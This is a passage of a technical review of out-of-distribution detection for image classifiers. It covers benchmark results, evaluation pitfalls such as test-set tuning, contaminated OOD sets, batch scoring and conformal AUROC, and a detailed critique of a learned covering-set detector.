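| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | 88.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
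| Nearest neighbors | 90.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 73.1% | 80.5% | 69.0% | 92.2% |

No detector is best on every benchmark. ASH has the best ImageNet results in the table and the worst on CIFAR-10. Some detectors' scores also vary more from one trained network to another, so repeated runs matter more for them. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over the three networks was 2.4 points for Mahalanobis distance and 0.2 for nearest neighbors.

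The two versions of OpenOOD use opposite conventions for FPR95, so their published FPR95 figures aren't comparable.

### Familiar objects in altered images

A full-spectrum test adds altered ID images that the detector should still accept. Zhang and colleagues took them from ImageNet-C (corruptions such as blur and noise), ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs of the same classes). They kept the OOD images the same.

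Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. For the softmax detector, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier to sort images into broad groups before choosing a class, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The results are even worse for the altered images alone. The ID test set has 45,000 ordinary photographs, 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, so 50,000 of the 95,000 images are altered or newly collected. AUROC is an average over pairs, which gives

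60.8% = (45/95) × 76.0% + (50/95) × A,

where A is the AUROC for the added images. Solving for A gives about 47%. The softmax detector therefore does slightly worse than chance at telling near-OOD images from these familiar objects.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept altered images, because a person wouldn't call a blurred dog a new kind of object and the classifier might still name it correctly. But the classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on the ordinary photographs and 54.4% on the full mixture, which implies that it was right on only about 35% of the added images. Flagging many of them would be sensible if the detector is meant to prevent wrong answers, but a mistake if it is meant to find new classes. The full-spectrum test measures only how well a detector finds new classes.

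Calibration doesn't settle the matter either. A covering set calibrated on ordinary photographs has no coverage guarantee for drawings, because the two aren't exchangeable.

### Tuning or training on the test outliers

Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, chose settings using test data. This inflates the results, because the settings are tuned to outliers that a deployed system wouldn't have in advance.

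Chance adds to the effect. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and the measured FPR95 values have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the lowest value will be about 3.7 points too low on average. The real bias is usually smaller because different settings of one detector tend to make the same mistakes.

Training on outliers similar to the test outliers can have a larger effect. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier with example outliers. On CIFAR-100 it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, while no detector using the ordinary classifier exceeded 81.1%. However, its training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, which makes up half of the near-OOD average. On far-OOD images it reached 81.4%, slightly below nearest neighbors. Version 1.5 of the benchmark at least keeps the categories of the training and test outliers separate.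 Some of them overlapped in the first version, and Zhang and colleagues say this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

### OOD images that contain familiar objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues examined samples from popular OOD test sets for ImageNet and found that many images, more than half in some sets, contained an ImageNet class. SSB-hard and Textures, both in OpenOOD v1.5, also contain such images.

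If a share c of the supposed OOD images are really ID, the measured miss rate is

(1 − c) × m + c × a,

where m is the miss rate on genuine OOD images and a is the share of the mislabeled images that the detector accepts. A perfect detector has m = 0. But if 40% of a test set were mislabeled and the detector accepted 95% of those images, as it does for ordinary ID images, its FPR95 would still be 38%.

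Real detectors may accept far fewer of the mislabeled images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and the lowest FPR95 on Places was 25.3%. If half of the Places images were mislabeled, that detector accepted at most about 51% of the mislabeled ones, even if it flagged every genuine OOD image. Many of the mislabeled images probably show a whole scene in which the familiar object is small. The benchmark counts flagging such an image as correct, so a detector can score better by missing the object.

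*COSTARR* (2025) examined images from Places that its detector accepted and a rival flagged, and found similar images in ImageNet's training data. It excluded test sets with more than 20% contamination from its main results. Excluding datasets can favor a method, but the cutoff used contamination estimates that Bitterwolf and colleagues had already published.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images, and checked each one by hand. Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled the clean images the NINCO team had identified in 11 older test sets. On EVA02-L, the best FPR95 averaged 22.6% over the 11 full sets and was 12.2% on the pooled clean images. The older sets don't contribute equally to the pool, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

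The ID data contain errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabeling project could not assign to any class. They found that 655 showed an object outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 962 contained an object from one of those classes, and 980 were too ambiguous to decide.

On a new OOD test made from the 655 images, the lowest FPR95 with EVA02-L was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The images came from the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't separate them by photographic style. ImageNet's original annotators had also mislabeled them, which makes them unusually hard, so 65.0% is not an estimate of the miss rate on typical outliers.

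Leaving these images in the ID test set has little effect on the false alarm rate. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 validation images flags 2,500. If those include 35% of the 655 mislabeled images, or about 229, the false alarm rate on the other images is 4.6% instead of 5%.

A more damaging error is to label a class OOD but leave its examples in the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports this error in a deployed benchmark. The detector then learns to treat the supposed outliers as in-distribution, and the ranking can reverse.

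### Different networks and selective retraining

Changing the network can matter more than changing the detector. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 82.2%. This 4-point gain is nearly twice ASH's lead over the softmax detector on the ordinary network.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. With each network's best detector, FPR95 on their 655 images ranged from 80.2% for a ResNet-50 to 64.4% for DINOv3-7B. On those two networks, the best detector beat the second best by only 2.1 and 2.8 points. A version of Mahalanobis++ was best on six of the eight networks.

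*ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that pretrained models may have seen images similar to the OOD test images, which makes OOD detection look easier than it is. For example, the 980 categories in SSB-hard come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and several of the networks Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had trained on ImageNet-21K labels before fine-tuning. Those networks may have learned features for classes that the test treats as new.

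Retraining the network for only some methods creates a similar problem. RotPred trains a network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class. Its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 88.4%, while the best result without retraining was 82.9%. To tell whether the score or the retrained network caused the improvement, a researcher would have to apply the other scores to the retrained network.

Retraining can also make the classifier less accurate. CSI, another method that retrains the network, classified 61.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary network. Reporting only the OOD result would leave out this drop in accuracy.

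### Letting a detector see other test inputs

Most detectors score each input using only that input and data fixed in advance, but some, like Forte, also use the other test inputs. Song, Song and Ermon (2019) did this deliberately in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over a batch, so each image's score can depend on the images processed with it.

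*DisCoPatch* (2025) tested the same detector at different batch sizes, with every batch either all ID or all OOD. With ImageNet as the ID data, the detector's near-OOD AUROC was 64.9% when it processed images one at a time, 95.7% in batches of 32 and 99.3% in batches of 64.

Averaging alone can produce an improvement like this. Suppose ID scores are normal with mean 0 and OOD scores are normal with mean 0.5, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring images separately gives an AUROC of 64%. If each batch is all ID or all OOD, and every image gets its batch's average score, AUROC rises to 98% with 32 images per batch and 99.8% with 64. The individual scores are no more informative than before, but the detector now uses the whole batch to make one decision. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) calls access to a batch of OOD data at test time "a strong and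 impractical assumption".

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores the embeddings of the test images that have looked most out-of-distribution so far, and gives a new image a higher OOD score if it resembles them. On CIFAR-100, its far-OOD AUROC was 93.6%, compared with 82.4% for ordinary nearest neighbors. The near-OOD AUROC rose only from 80.2% to 82.1%.

The method also changes which ID reference images are used, and some of this gain may come from choosing them better. As with Forte, using other test inputs helps most when many similar outliers arrive, such as the digits in a far-OOD test set. The researchers have in mind a hospital that starts to see many cases of a new disease.

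These results depend on how many OOD inputs arrive and in what order. *TTL* (2026) therefore repeats its tests with three random orders. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) varied the share of OOD inputs and found that methods that update the network during testing struggled to balance accuracy on known classes with detection of unknown ones, partly because the updates included OOD inputs.

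### Conformal AUROC

Even a carefully designed benchmark has a limited number of test images. To see how this affects AUROC, place the threshold at the score of each OOD test input in turn and record the false alarm rate. Apart from ties, AUROC is one minus the average of these rates:

AUROC = 1 − (1/m) Σ F(sⱼ),

where s₁, …, sₘ are the OOD scores and F(t) is the share of ID test inputs that score at least t. With an unlucky sample of ID inputs, F can be lower than the true false alarm rate, which makes AUROC too high.

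Novello and colleagues replace F with an upper limit F⁺, using the corrections that Bates and colleagues developed for p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the ID sample, the true false alarm rate is no higher than F⁺(t) at every threshold t. Using F⁺ in the AUROC formula gives the conformal AUROC.

They re-evaluated the OpenOOD detectors in 2024 with a ResNet-18. These are the near-OOD results for CIFAR-100 with δ = 1%:

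| Detector | Ordinary AUROC | Conformal AUROC | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | 80.4% | 78.9% | 1.5 points |
| Energy | 80.8% | 79.4% | 1.5 points |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 56.9% | 1.9 points |
| Nearest neighbors | 80.3% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |

Raising the false alarm rates enough to be 99% sure they aren't understated lowers AUROC by one to two points, which is more than the gaps between the softmax, energy and nearest-neighbor detectors, all within 0.6 points of each other. The correction is about as large as expected. With n ID images, the simplest upper limit adds a constant √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to every false alarm rate. For 9,000 images and δ = 1%, that is 1.7 points, and halving it would take four times as many images.

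The order of the three detectors can still be meaningful. They all score the same ID images, so an unlucky sample tends to affect them in the same way, and the correction leaves their order unchanged. A direct test would resample the images many times and compute the difference between two detectors each time. In Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs, energy beat softmax by 0.6 points, with standard deviations of about 0.1 over the three networks, so that lead is probably real for this setup. Softmax and nearest neighbors differed by only 0.1 points, which is effectively a tie.

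Small test sets need much larger corrections. On a hepatitis dataset, Novello and colleagues' correction with δ = 5% lowered the AUROC of isolation forest, a detector built from random decision trees, from 70% to 54%.

Conformal AUROC accounts for sampling variation in the ID inputs but not in the OOD inputs. For a fixed threshold, Rozumnyi and colleagues give the standard error of a miss rate p measured on n OOD images as √(p(1 − p)/n). This error is at most 2.0 percentage points for their 655 images and 0.7 points for NINCO. The formula assumes that the images are independent, but NINCO's images come from only 64 classes. If a detector tended to accept or reject whole classes, the standard error for a new selection of classes could be as high as 6 points.

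### A fair protocol for set-based detectors

A fair test of a covering set needs separate data for fitting, calibration and testing. For CIFAR-100, a researcher could divide the images like this:

| Images | Use |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 training images | Training the network and fitting the region's center and shape |
| 1,000 ID validation images, with separate OOD validation images | Choosing settings and the type of region |
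| 4,000 ID calibration images | Setting the boundary, after everything else is fixed |
| 5,000 ID test images and the OOD test sets | Measuring coverage, AUROC and FPR95 |

Alkhatib and Tay followed the same principle for their ellipsoid. They used half of their calibration data to estimate the covariance matrix and the other half to set the boundary.

Researchers should report the realized coverage, the share of ID test images inside the calibrated region, beside FPR95, which doesn't depend on calibration. The miss rate at the calibrated boundary can't replace FPR95, because a region that is too small catches more outliers even if the score is no better. For example, suppose ID scores are normal with mean 0, OOD scores are normal with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A region with 95% coverage then misses 36% of outliers, while one with 92.5% coverage misses 29%.

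Realized coverage normally deviates somewhat from 95%. With 4,000 calibration images and 5,000 test images, its standard deviation is about 0.5 points, so it should fall between 94.1% and 95.9% about 95% of the time. A result well outside this range suggests that the calibration and test images aren't exchangeable or that calibration data influenced the score. Repeating the split several times would make a consistent error easier to see.

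All detectors should use the same trained networks and the same cleaned OOD datasets. Methods that retrain the network belong in a separate comparison that includes the classifier's accuracy.

The researcher should first score each test input alone, with all reference data fixed, and can then repeat the test in mixed batches, with OOD shares of perhaps 1%, 10% and 50% and several random orders. Scores from an ordinary ball or ellipsoid shouldn't change. But Alkhatib and Tay's OOD score compares an input with negatives drawn from the dataset under test, so scoring an input alone would require a fixed set of negatives from somewhere else. If a detector does better in batches, the researcher should also check its coverage at each OOD share, because the batch affects ID scores too.

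## How learned covering sets scored against other detectors

Alkhatib and Tay trained their covering sets to contain altered copies of a photograph and exclude other photographs, then used the same sets to detect OOD images. In the revised version of their paper, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the single-norm set had an AUROC of 99.8% on house numbers and 94.9% on CIFAR-10. The best other detectors scored 90.4% and 79.8%, respectively.

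A 15-point lead on CIFAR-10 would be remarkable. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, no detector using an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier exceeded 81.1% on near-OOD images. But the new result relies on a score that compares each input with a sample of other images, so it may depend heavily on where those images come from.

### Results with CIFAR-100 as the ID data

These figures are from the earlier version of the paper. The number after ± is the standard deviation over random seeds.

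| Detector | House numbers, AUROC | House numbers, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | 78.3% ± 0.1 | 54.2% ± 0.3 | 79.8% ± 0.0 | 56.4% ± 0.1 |
| Energy | 77.6% ± 0.2 | 54.0% ± 0.6 | 79.9% ± 0.0 | 56.4% ± 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.8% ± 0.0 | 54.4% ± 0.0 | 71.4% ± 0.0 | 72.3% ± 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbors | 32.1% ± 1.2 | 91.8% ± 0.5 | 19.7% ± 0.4 | 98.7% ± 0.1 |
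| COMBOOD | 90.4% ± 0.0 | 41.5% ± 0.0 | 78.6% ± 0.0 | 60.8% ± 0.0 |
| D-KNN | 80.4% ± 0.0 | 55.9% ± 0.0 | 78.1% ± 0.0 | 62.6% ± 0.0 |
| CIDER | 77.5% ± 0.3 | 54.6% ± 0.6 | 77.8% ± 0.1 | 59.5% ± 0.3 |
| ViM | 83.4% ± 0.0 | 50.5% ± 0.0 | 72.9% ± 0.0 | 65.2% ± 0.0 |
| Single norm, exclusion | 98.2% ± 0.4 | 8.1% ± 3.4 | 91.8% ± 0.5 | 49.9% ± 3.6 |
| Generalized, exclusion | 98.0% ± 0.2 | 8.3% ± 0.2 | 88.2% ± 1.0 | 63.8% ± 6.9 |
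| Single norm, volume | 96.2% ± 2.0 | 23.1% ± 13.8 | 96.2% ± 0.2 | 22.2% ± 2.3 |
| Generalized, volume | 99.2% ± 0.2 | 1.7% ± 1.5 | 95.1% ± 0.6 | 35.5% ± 5.4 |
| Single norm, combined | 96.8% ± 1.6 | 20.2% ± 12.9 | 95.7% ± 1.4 | 28.9% ± 12.8 |
| Generalized, combined | 99.2% ± 0.2 | 1.7% ± 0.9 | 95.4% ± 0.3 | 34.5% ± 2.3 |

Every learned set beat every rival on AUROC. Alkhatib and Tay write that the same is true of FPR95, but the generalized set trained for exclusion is an exception on CIFAR-10. It missed 63.8% of OOD images, a higher share than five of the eight rivals missed, even though its AUROC was eight points higher than any of theirs.

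FPR95 also varied a lot between seeds. For the single-norm set trained for volume, it averaged 23.1% on house numbers, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. The seeds changed the learned shape and the sampled pairs, but every run started from the same downloaded network, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the results would vary with newly trained networks.

### Results with other ID data

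With ImageNet100 as the in-distribution data, the sets trained for volume went from among the best to the worst. The table shows AUROC, with FPR95 in parentheses.

| Detector | NINCO | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 89.9% (33.7%) | 90.2% (21.8%) |
| COMBOOD | 89.5% (42.2%) | 98.7% (4.7%) |
| Single norm, exclusion | 94.3% (49.8%) | 99.1% (0.3%) |
| Single norm, exclusion and contrastive loss | 96.9% (17.8%) | 99.3% (0.0%) |
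| Generalized, exclusion | 86.1% (75.5%) | 96.6% (15.2%) |
| Single norm, volume | 64.6% (90.9%) | 61.8% (97.4%) |
| Generalized, volume | 67.6% (90.5%) | 71.0% (98.2%) |

Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the two volume-trained sets did worse than chance at that threshold on Textures. A developer who chose the kind of set that did best on CIFAR-100 would have had a nearly useless detector on Textures.

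With STL10 as the ID data, the best learned set's lead over COMBOOD on house numbers was only 3.1 points, compared with 8.8 on CIFAR-100:

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMBOOD | 96.7% (17.8%) | 83.9% (50.0%) | 85.0% (49.3%) | 78.0% (58.1%) |
| Generalized, exclusion | 99.8% (0.1%) | 98.3% (5.5%) | 98.6% (4.7%) | 98.4% (6.5%) |
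| Single norm, exclusion | 98.7% (1.2%) | 92.0% (61.0%) | 93.3% (59.0%) | 93.7% (45.4%) |
| Generalized, exclusion and contrastive loss | 95.4% (31.1%) | 92.8% (39.8%) | 91.0% (49.4%) | 82.2% (79.3%) |

COMBOOD beat the generalized set with the contrastive loss on both measures for house numbers, and nearly matched its FPR95 on CIFAR-100. It also had a lower FPR95 than the single-norm set on both CIFAR collections. The contrastive loss had helped a lot on ImageNet100, but it made the generalized set worse on all four OOD collections.

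In the CIFAR-10 column, most of the "OOD" images aren't OOD by Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule, because STL10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten classes. A detector that separates the two datasets with an AUROC of 98.3% must be responding to something other than new kinds of object, perhaps the lower resolution of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Better exclusion did not always mean better detection

Alkhatib and Tay argue that training makes the sets exclude ID negatives and that this separation breaks down on OOD data. They therefore treat a low exclusion rate as a sign of an OOD input. If they are right, the sets that exclude the most ID negatives may be the best detectors.

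The earlier version reports results for six sets trained without the contrastive loss. On ImageNet100, sets that excluded more ID negatives tended to have higher AUROC on NINCO, as expected (rank correlation 0.94). But on CIFAR-100, sets that excluded more tended to have lower AUROC on the CIFAR-10 images (rank correlation −0.94). The best detector of the six there was the single-norm set trained for volume, which excluded the fewest ID negatives, 56.8%.

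The reversal may come from how that version computes the score, which is the share of an input's negatives that fall inside the set. This works best when the boundary is wider than the typical distance from an OOD input to its negatives but narrower than that distance for an ID input. The score may not separate the two if the boundary is so tight that it excludes the negatives of both, or so loose that it includes them. The boundary may have been too loose on ImageNet100, where the single-norm set trained for volume already contained 72% of ID negatives, leaving little room for OOD inputs to score higher.

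### The input is always inside its own set

Alkhatib and Tay build a new covering set around each test input, so the input is at the center and can never be outside. Set membership could serve as an OOD test if a detector instead stored the sets of many ID anchors and flagged any input that falls outside all of them.

What the detector measures is how far other images are from the input. In the revised version, the score is

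s(x) = −[D(Z, N₁) + … + D(Z, N_k)]/(kt),

where Z is the input's embedding, N₁ to N_k are the embeddings of its negatives, D is the learned distance and t is the calibrated threshold. An input therefore counts as strange when its negatives are *close*. Most distance detectors work the other way round, although they measure the distance to stored ID embeddings.

Dividing every score by the same threshold t does not change the order of the scores, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Alkhatib and Tay would have got identical results if they had skipped calibration and set t to 1. The coverage guarantee therefore does not affect these figures, which depend only on the network, the learned distance and the choice of negatives.

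In the earlier version, the threshold matters because it decides which negatives count as inside the set. Alkhatib and Tay also found that subtracting the share of positives outside the set improved the results slightly. But the guarantee covers only ID positives, so it doesn't determine the false alarm rate of a detector based on this score.

### How companions can change the score

Alkhatib and Tay say that they sample positives and negatives "for the given dataset" to compute the scores. This probably means that the negatives for a CIFAR-100 photograph are other CIFAR-100 photographs, and the negatives for a house number are other house numbers. Their explanation fits this reading, since they say positives and negatives become harder to separate when the learned sets are applied to OOD data.

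Suppose the threshold is 10, and consider a single house-number image with three different samples of four negatives:

| Negatives | Distances | Mean | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four house numbers | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Two house numbers, two CIFAR-100 photographs | 5, 6, 14, 15 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Four CIFAR-100 photographs | 12, 14, 15, 19 | 15 | −1.5 |

If an ordinary CIFAR-100 photograph lies at distances of 13, 14, 16 and 17 from four others, its score is also −1.5. The house number therefore gets the same score as the photograph when it is grouped with photographs, but is rated much more anomalous than the photograph when it is grouped with other house numbers, even though its embedding and the learned distance are the same in both cases.

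For a general formula, let a be the average distance between two OOD inputs, b the average distance between an OOD input and an ID input, and c the average distance between two ID inputs. If each dataset supplies its own negatives, the average gap between ID and OOD distances is c − a. If the negatives come from a mixed stream with a share q of OOD inputs, the gap is

q(b − a) + (1 − q)(c − b).

In the example, a is 6 and both b and c are 15. The gap is 9 with separate datasets but 0.09 in a stream with 1% house numbers. With 20 negatives per input, about 82% of the house numbers in that stream would have no other house number among their negatives.

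When each dataset supplies its own negatives, the score also doesn't depend on where the OOD embeddings lie. Adding the same vector to every house-number embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged, so their scores stay the same even if this puts them in the middle of the CIFAR-100 embeddings. The score measures how tightly a dataset clusters. House numbers might well cluster tightly in a network trained to recognize objects and animals, because its training didn't require it to distinguish a 3 from a 7. A varied OOD dataset could scatter more widely than the ID data and be scored as more familiar, however far it was from the ID data.

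A detector may legitimately use other test inputs if this is disclosed. Song and colleagues used them because even sophisticated statistics based on each image's own likelihood had failed. But Alkhatib and Tay compare their results with detectors such as softmax and energy, which score one image at a time.

It is unconfirmed that the negatives came from the dataset under test, since "the given dataset" could conceivably mean CIFAR-100 throughout. Only the evaluation code or a clarification from Alkhatib and Tay would settle this.

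### If the negatives were ID images

Drawing all negatives from CIFAR-100 would remove the companion problem, but the score would then have an odd meaning. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the average squared distance from x to a collection of negatives is

‖x − μ‖² + V,

where μ is the average of the negatives and V is their average squared distance from μ. V is the same for every input if the negatives are fixed, so squared distances would rank inputs by how far they are from the average ID embedding, with the *nearest* counted as strangest. This reverses the order that a ball around the average would give. The actual score averages plain distances, but should behave similarly when the shape is an ellipsoid. An input far from all the ID data would look completely familiar.

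Such a score could still work on real images if unfamiliar images produce weak activations, which would put their embeddings close to the origin. Suppose ID embeddings have length 10, OOD embeddings have length 3, and any two embeddings are at right angles. Two ID embeddings are then 14.1 apart, an OOD embedding is 10.4 from an ID embedding, and two OOD embeddings are 4.2 apart. OOD inputs would score higher than ID inputs whether the OOD inputs were compared with ID or OOD negatives, but the gap would be more than twice as large with OOD negatives.

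If the results hold up with fixed ID negatives, they could show that short embeddings are a useful sign of OOD inputs on this network. But a developer could use that sign by measuring each embedding's length, without a covering set.

### Why nearest neighbors fell below chance

The nearest-neighbor results suggest that embedding length matters on the CIFAR-100 network. The detector's AUROCs were 32.1% on house numbers and 19.7% on CIFAR-10, so it usually rated OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. The revised version's figures are almost the same. By contrast, nearest neighbors got about 80% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and D-KNN got 78.1% on CIFAR-10 with Alkhatib and Tay's own network.

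A sign error in code shared by all three experiments can't be the whole explanation for the detector's AUROC of 19.7% on CIFAR-10. Reversing the order of its scores would raise that to 80.3%, the highest of any rival there, but would push its results in the other two experiments below 50%. It scored 55.4% and 61.2% with ImageNet100 as the ID data, and between 54.2% and 57.9% with STL10.

Missing normalization is a better explanation, because Sun and colleagues found that ID embeddings tend to be longer than OOD embeddings. Suppose an ID embedding of length 10 is at an angle of 60° to its nearest stored embedding, also of length 10. The distance between them is 10. An OOD embedding of length 3 at 75° to the same stored embedding is only 9.7 away, so it looks more familiar even though its direction is less similar. Scaling every embedding to length 1 changes the distances to 1.00 and 1.22,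 which correctly places the ID embedding closer.

Detectors therefore normally compare the directions of embeddings. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, uses the cosine distance to the k-th nearest training embedding. Yang and colleagues point out that this gives the same decisions as Euclidean distance between normalized embeddings, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v when u and v have length 1. Alkhatib and Tay label their version "KNN (ℓ2)", which could mean that they used Euclidean distance or that they normalized the embeddings.

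If the embeddings weren't normalized, their length could explain both the worst result in the table and some of the best ones. Short OOD embeddings lie close to other embeddings, which would hurt the nearest-neighbor detector, where closeness indicates a familiar input, and help the covering-set score, where it indicates an unfamiliar one. A rerun with normalized embeddings would show how much of the covering-set score's lead depends on embedding length.

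### CIDER and the missing comparisons

Alkhatib and Tay trained CIDER with the backbone frozen, presumably to compare all methods on the same network. This is reasonable, but it kept CIDER from reshaping most of the features its distance score depends on. The learned sets with the contrastive loss were less restricted because their training also updated the penultimate layer's weights.

Freezing the backbone may not have hurt CIDER much on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC of 77.8% on CIFAR-10 was higher than the 73.1% near-OOD average for the fully trained version in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, although the networks and OOD images differ. With STL10, CIDER was unstable. Its FPR95 on house numbers averaged 41.7% with a standard deviation of 30.2 points over three seeds, so that average is a poor guide to what a successful training run could achieve.

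The published comparison with CIFAR-100 also omits some simpler detectors. Including Mahalanobis++ would show how much normalization alone improves a distance detector. Adding a plain ball and an ellipsoid, scored like the learned sets by distance to negatives, would be even more informative, because if an untrained ball got an AUROC of 95%, learning the shape would have contributed almost nothing.

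### A rerun that would settle the matter

The easiest check needs no OOD data. A researcher could take the CIFAR-100 test photographs of bicycles, which are all ID, and draw each one's negatives only from the other bicycles. Bicycles should cluster more tightly than CIFAR-100 as a whole. If the detector flags most of them as OOD, its score depends on how similar the negatives are rather than on whether the input is familiar.

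A full rerun would use the three CIFAR-100 networks and the cleaned OOD collections of OpenOOD v1.5, and keep the learned distance fixed while changing only the negatives:

1. **Negatives from the dataset under test.** This should reproduce the published results if the natural reading is correct.
2. **Fixed ID negatives.** The researcher draws perhaps 1,000 CIFAR-100 training images once, before seeing any test input, and uses them for every input.
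3. **Negatives from a mixed stream.** OOD inputs make up 1%, 10% or 50% of the stream, in several random orders, and each input's negatives come from the inputs that arrived before it.

A high AUROC with only the dataset's own negatives would mean that the detector recognizes tightly clustered datasets. If AUROC stays high with fixed ID negatives, the researcher should compare the detector with embedding length alone and repeat the test with normalized embeddings. In the mixed stream, AUROC with 1% OOD inputs would show how well the detector handles rare outliers, and a rise at 50% would measure how much it benefits from the presence of similar inputs.

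The rerun should also include a detector that tests membership of the covering sets. It would store ID anchors A₁, …, A_m and use the score

s(x) = minᵢ D(Aᵢ, x),

so that an input passes if it falls inside at least one anchor's set. The developer would have to calibrate this minimum distance on separate ID inputs, because a threshold that covers 95% of positives around their own anchors doesn't guarantee a 5% false alarm rate for the union of all the sets. Comparing the result with normalized nearest neighbors, using the same stored images, would show whether the learned shapes improve detection when each input has to be judged alone.

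## When set-based detectors gain and lose accuracy

A covering set method can work well on one system and badly on another. It can distinguish OOD from ID inputs only by differences that the network's embeddings preserve, and its guarantee holds only while new ID inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. Even when the embeddings preserve those differences and exchangeability holds, outliers may be too rare for the test to find them without raising many false alarms.

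### The network and the number of classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer they fine-tuned. The ID datasets had 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 20 (CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader ones), 100 (CIFAR-100) or 200 (Tiny ImageNet). They grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's embedding space. For example, house numbers are at a middle distance from CIFAR-100, while textures and scenes are far.

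Their measures count the errors that remain as a detector accepts more and more inputs, with each accepted OOD image as an error, so the figures aren't comparable with AUROC. These are the scores that most often tied for best:

| Network | Finding the classifier's own mistakes | Near-OOD | Middle and far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-13 | Softmax-based scores | Energy, largest logit, nearest-neighbor guidance | Similarity to class prototypes, distance to the decision boundary, nearest-neighbor guidance |
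| Vision transformer | Softmax-based scores | Gradient size, reconstruction error | Gradient size, reconstruction error |

Nearest-neighbor guidance combines a logit score with closeness to stored embeddings. Reconstruction error measures how much of a nonlinearly transformed embedding lies outside the main directions of variation.

On the convolutional network, geometric scores gained the advantage as the OOD images became less similar to the training data and the number of classes grew. One likely reason is that a classifier with many similar classes divides its probability among them even for a familiar image, which makes the top softmax probability less informative. Geometric scores can also benefit from neural collapse. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-13's embeddings pointed in almost the same direction as their class average, so an OOD embedding that fell between two classes was easy to detect.

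Neural collapse can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-13 was also close to collapse on CIFAR-10, where energy and the largest logit did well. The transformer showed less collapse, but it differed from VGG-13 in both architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell which of the two changed the ranking. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the original Mahalanobis score but not Mahalanobis++, the strongest ellipsoid detector, so we don't know where it would have ranked.

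Monte Carlo dropout, which combines the outputs of repeated runs of the network with random units switched off, also generally helped more often when there were more classes. With 50 runs, it improved the best result in one of nine tests with 10 classes, five of nine with 20, five of nine with 100, and all nine with 200. Many of the differences were small.

### Directions that training discards

Most benchmarks use varied training images, but many real systems handle only one kind, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that training on a single kind makes outliers harder to detect. If every training image is a microscope slide, the features that distinguish slides from other pictures don't help to tell one tissue from another. Keeping those features doesn't lower the training loss, and regularization, which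 penalizes large weights, tends to remove them.

A detector can't recover a difference that the network has dropped completely, as with the overlapping dog and cat embeddings. If the network has only shrunk the directions that would reveal an outlier, the region's shape matters. Suppose ID embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in most directions but 0.01 in one, and an outlier is 0.05 from the average in that one. This adds only 0.0025 to the squared distance that a ball uses, but 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance. However, many detectors add a constant to the variances for numerical stability. A constant of 0.01 reduces the increase from 25 to about 0.25, which removes nearly all of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage.

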